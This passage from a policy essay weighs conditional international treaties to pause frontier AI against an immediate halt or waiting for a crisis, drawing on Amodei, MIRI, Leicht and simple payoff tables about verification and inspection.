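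Amodei's summary of the three steps includes no indicator that would start the coordination with China, and he notes that the steps need not happen strictly in order. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training. The closest thing to a threshold is one of the five principles for legislation he proposed in November, a set of "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors without people. Such a law would bind companies under one government. Extending it to a rival state would raise all the problems of measuring how much of the research AI does.

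The September essay does contain an informal trigger, though. Amodei thinks pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He would slow down when models are capable enough to study but not yet able to do catastrophic damage, and he judged that this time had arrived. However, there is no agreed test that a government could use to dispute his judgment.

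Amodei could gain if his rivals slowed down, so some suspicion is reasonable. Wagman thought it fair to ask whether such warnings serve a company's competitive interests, but found them much harder to dismiss after the summer's events and the essay. In November Amodei called a pause or a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This puts him at odds with MIRI, which wants a halt that might last for decades.

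### The case for restricting at once

Scher and colleagues argue against choosing to "wait and pause later" because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities, so the world might not notice when it is time to pause. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies either, so the first article of their draft bans both building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and activities that "materially advance" towards it.

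They also expect waiting to make verification harder. Companies will spread more chips around the world, and governments that come to see AI's military importance may build secret facilities, which probably did not exist when the draft appeared in 2025. Sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, inspectors who start three years later will face annual sales about sixteen times as large. Chips sold before monitoring begins also remain a problem even if they become a smaller share of the total, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips.

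In the earlier calculations, which valued averting the danger at 50, the state with the shorter timeline preferred an immediate halt once it thought the chance of a miss was above 15 percent, and the state with the longer timeline always refused one. With those numbers, MIRI's argument about the point of no return could persuade only the first state.

MIRI researchers would dispute the value of 50 for averting the danger. They think superintelligence built with today's methods could kill everyone, and they say even a 10 percent chance of that should be enough to make governments act. Suppose averting the danger is worth 1,000 and the cost of a needless halt is still 30. A state that puts the chance of the capability at 20 percent now values an immediate halt at 176, and prefers it to a triggered one if the trigger would miss the danger more than 12 percent of the time. Both governments would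 then sign the immediate halt despite their different timelines.

The dispute is partly about how bad the outcome could be. If both governments feared extinction, waiting for a milestone would be a risky way to avoid a modest sacrifice. If at least one thinks the danger is serious but limited, an agreement triggered by a milestone may be the only kind it will sign. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that there was no political will for the agreement they proposed.

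They also acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. They doubt a short pause would be enough. Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but making superintelligence safe may take much longer.

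Even they do not expect the whole agreement to take effect at once. Their plan begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds restrictions as political will grows. If political will grows only gradually, the practical alternative to a conditional treaty in 2026 is some early measures and no halt, which weakens the case for rejecting a conditional promise.

### The case for waiting for a crisis

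Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks governments will not agree in advance on either version, and names "conditional commitments" among the arrangements likely to fail. The United States, which builds most of the leading models, needs little from other countries to govern them and wants concessions on other matters instead. Checking compliance would expose model weights and training methods that both powers have begun to guard. Smaller states have too little leverage to force the issue.

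Leicht also argues that governments disagree too much about how important AI is. His example is an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced chips. Leicht writes that a foreign ministry that understood the stakes would have bargained hard over its tier, and hardly any did. A government that gives AI so little attention will not put much effort into a treaty about it.

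According to the theory of bets, the same disagreement makes a deal possible. Both accounts can be right because they concern different stages of an agreement. A government that thinks AI is unimportant will promise a lot for little in return, but it will send junior officials to negotiate and will not prepare its leaders to keep the promise.

Leicht mainly worries about what happens when such a government starts paying serious attention to AI. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the officials, long-negotiated compromises counted for little, and the act nearly failed. Leicht expects many more shifts like this, each changing what governments fear and what they hope to gain. If a treaty took years to negotiate, several of these shifts would happen during the negotiations.

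The trigger of a conditional treaty would itself be an awakening, perhaps the largest. That would threaten a one-sided bet more than a mutual halt. When the danger becomes real, a state that wanted to halt in that event has more reason to honour the agreement, while a state that agreed to halt in exchange for payment sees for the first time what it gave up. But the awakening may also be about an issue the drafters ignored. If voters are angry about lost jobs when a treaty on hacking takes effect, leaders will want to renegotiate it.

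Leicht proposes that experts write short texts now and keep them "in the drawer" until a crisis makes governments want them. The texts should be narrow, use the language of the policy area they affect, and still be useful if leaders adopt only part of them at a late-night summit. Possible occasions include an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue states, or an arms race that has become too expensive. The naval powers signed the Washington treaty in 1922 only when Britain could no longer afford the competition and the United States had little need for more ships.

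Leicht acknowledges that crisis diplomacy can go badly, as it did at Versailles, where leaders sidelined the experts. Diplomacy in 2026 has partly matched his forecast. The American and Chinese understandings are bilateral, narrow, and part of a wider trade bargain. But the two governments set up their dialogue and incident channel without waiting for a catastrophe, which suggests that some preparation is possible beforehand.

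### Whether a state that expects never to pay will prepare

The defence of a conditional treaty against both MIRI and Leicht is that it requires states to give up little now and puts inspection in place early. The early start matters because inspectors need much longer to find a country's chips than leaders need to adopt a paragraph. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July on a letter whose signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, wanted a way to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research but said that the necessary tools did not yet exist. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

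The two parts of the defence conflict, however. A treaty places little burden on states before the trigger only if it requires little inspection, but getting inspectors in place early requires states to spend money and expose secrets from the start. A state that expects the trigger to come late or never will want the treaty with little inspection.

Suppose a mutual halt is worth 50 to each state if both have prepared for it, but only 25 if they have not, because inspectors need months to begin work and developers finish the dangerous model in the meantime. Preparing lowers each state's payoff by 8. As before, one state puts the chance of the capability at 80 percent and the other at 20 percent.

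| | Early-expecting state | Late-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| Neither prepares | 0.8 × 25 = 20 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| Both prepare | 0.8 × 50 − 8 = 32 | 0.2 × 50 − 8 = 2 |

The state that expects the milestone later would sign either treaty, since it would gain from both. But after signing, it does better by not preparing, so it will find reasons to postpone the work. The state that expects the milestone earlier can overcome this by paying its rival between 3 and 12 to prepare, provided it pays when inspectors have access rather than at signing.

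In a one-sided bet, the late-expecting state has a stronger motive to delay inspections, because a rival that cannot inspect its laboratories will find it hard to prove that the trigger has been met. A state paid the full 34 on signature could delay them as long as it liked. The early-expecting state could instead pay 6.8 a year for five years and stop whenever its inspectors lost access. Annual payments would also weaken the incentive to take the money and withdraw, since a state that left after two years would have received only 13.6.

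Past agreements give little reason to expect parties to prepare early unless the text requires it. Under the 150-kiloton treaty, the exchange of geological data had to wait for ratification, which took sixteen years. Anthropic had promised security measures for models it thought it might build within two years, but Karnofsky still saw no plausible way to have them ready. Even modest mutual checks are hard to arrange between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, though only those already public.

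Preparation that is useful now avoids the problem. If it brought the late-expecting state an immediate benefit of 4, that state would value the prepared treaty at 6 instead of 2, and would do the work without being paid. Scholefield and colleagues list measures governments could take soon. Laboratories could undergo security audits like those routine in other dangerous industries, cloud companies could report who is buying large amounts of compute, and companies could report incidents. Even a government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy has a reason to want these measures, because of the cyberattacks that worried the scientists in London.

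The measures a halt would need most are not the easiest to justify today. Reports on who rents cloud computing would help the police find criminals, but a rival government could not use them to judge how capable the strongest unreleased model is. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the U.S. and Chinese governments to use their dialogue to find a way to define urgent safety concerns together. A state that doubts it will ever need a halt would give up almost nothing by doing so, and the two governments would gain some of the language for a threshold. Access to unreleased models would be a much larger concession, and such a state has little reason to grant it unless its rival offers something in return.
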